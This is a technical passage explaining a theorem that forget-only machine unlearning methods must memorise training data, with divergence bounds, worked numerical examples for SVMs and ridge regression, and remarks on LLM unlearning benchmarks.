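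A frozen copy of the model wouldn't help, because it also contains only the number 5. Retain data would help if it included the next point. A sample containing only 20 would give the wrong result in both cases.

A similar problem can arise with a language model. The newspaper article and the encyclopedia entry both report an earthquake's magnitude, so a model trained on the article may state the magnitude whether or not the entry was also in its training data. If the model and the article don't show whether it was, a forget-only method can't determine whether the fact should stay.

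Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, turn this kind of example into a theorem. They let $A$ be the training procedure and $\bar A$ the unlearning method, which sees only the trained model and the forget set. Unlearning succeeds at level ε if, for every training set $D$ and every permitted forget set $D_f$,

$$d_\alpha\big(\bar A(A(D),D_f),\;\bar A(A(D_r),\varnothing)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

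Both sides are random outputs, and $d_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence between them, taken in whichever order gives the larger value:

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_k Q_k\left(\frac{P_k}{Q_k}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad\alpha>1$$

The right-hand side of the definition is the retrained model after an empty request, which removes nothing. This lets the unlearning method add random noise to its output even when training is deterministic.

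A method that always returned 0 would satisfy the definition but be useless. Radić and colleagues therefore also require that an empty request leave the model close to its original state, except with some small probability $u$.

#### The lower bound

The theorem applies to any learner with a shared-deletion example. This is a group of $N$ training sets that produce the same model, but whose retrained models lie far apart after the same data is deleted. When the trained models are identical and retraining has no randomness, one part of the bound is

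$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{N-1}{N}-\log u,\qquad\gamma=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}$$

In the example, $N$ is 2. Suppose an empty request moves the model by more than 6 with probability $u$ = 0.01. The ranges within 6 of the two correct results are 0 to 12 and 13 to 25, which don't overlap. The forget-only method has the same output distribution in both cases, so its output must fall outside at least one of these ranges at least half the time. The correct output falls outside that range at most 1 percent of the time, so anyone who saw enough outputs could tell the method's from the correct ones. With α = 2, the formula gives an ε of at least 3.2, or at least 7.8 if $u$ is 0.0001.

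Such examples exist for several standard learners. For a hard-margin support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible gap, deleting one training example can move the correct result arbitrarily far. If the unlearning method adds a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, no finite ε works for every training set.

The impossibility result can't hold for every learner, because a learner that stored its entire training set could delete any of it exactly. Radić and colleagues therefore also ask how much a model has to store.

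#### How much a model has to memorise

Memorisation here is measured by mutual information, the number of bits that the trained model reveals about its training set. The leftmost-point learner shows why the memorisation requirement grows with the number of deletions. Deleting the first point exposes the second, deleting the first two exposes the third, and so on. A model that must support deleting up to $m$ points therefore needs to remember many points that ordinary training would discard.

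Let $q$ be the number of possible positions divided by the number of training examples, and let ρ limit the probability that unlearning returns the wrong point. For a suitable random choice of training sets with at least $2m$ examples, the model must hold at least

$$m\,\big[\log q-\rho\log(q-1)-h(\rho)\big]$$

bits, where the logarithms are to base 2 and $h(\rho)=-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$. With 100 examples and 102,400 positions, $q$ is 1,024 and the ordinary learner's output carries 10 bits. Supporting up to 50 deletions without error would take at least 500 bits. If the method may be wrong 10 percent of the time, the minimum is about 427.

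Radić and colleagues study ridge regression, a standard way of fitting coefficients to data. They construct training sets in which the positive and negative labels in each category cancel out, so every fitted coefficient is zero and the model contains no information about which example had which label. Deleting one example upsets this balance in a direction that depends on the example's label, which the model didn't store. With 800 examples, supporting single deletions without error requires storing at least 158 bits.

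A developer could meet these requirements by storing extra information during training. But someone who asks for their data to be removed may object to a model designed to retain more of it.

#### What the theorem doesn't rule out

The theorem concerns a guarantee that holds for every training set and every request. A benchmark tests only a few requests on one training set, so a method can do well on it and still fail on an untested request. TOFU's forget quality compares a model with the retrained one only through their truth ratios on the forget questions. Radić and colleagues compare whole output distributions over models, so two models that gave identical answers could still count as different.

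Exact collisions are also less likely in a large language model, because two training sets would have to produce the same values for billions of parameters. A model trained on a fact twice, for example, may assign it a higher probability than one trained on it once. A version of the theorem covers trained models that are similar but not identical, but its bound weakens quickly as the models diverge. In the example with $u$ at 1 percent and α at 2, the bound falls to zero once the divergence between the two trained models exceeds about 0.9.

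Radić and colleagues don't dispute that forget-only methods can work in practice, but they suggest that the successes rely on easy requests, a stable model, a substitute for retain data, or a weaker definition of unlearning than matching a retrained model. FLAT and CALIBURN fit the last case, since their experiments mostly measure answers. Large models memorise much of their training data, but it is still unclear whether an unlearning method could find and use that memorised data.
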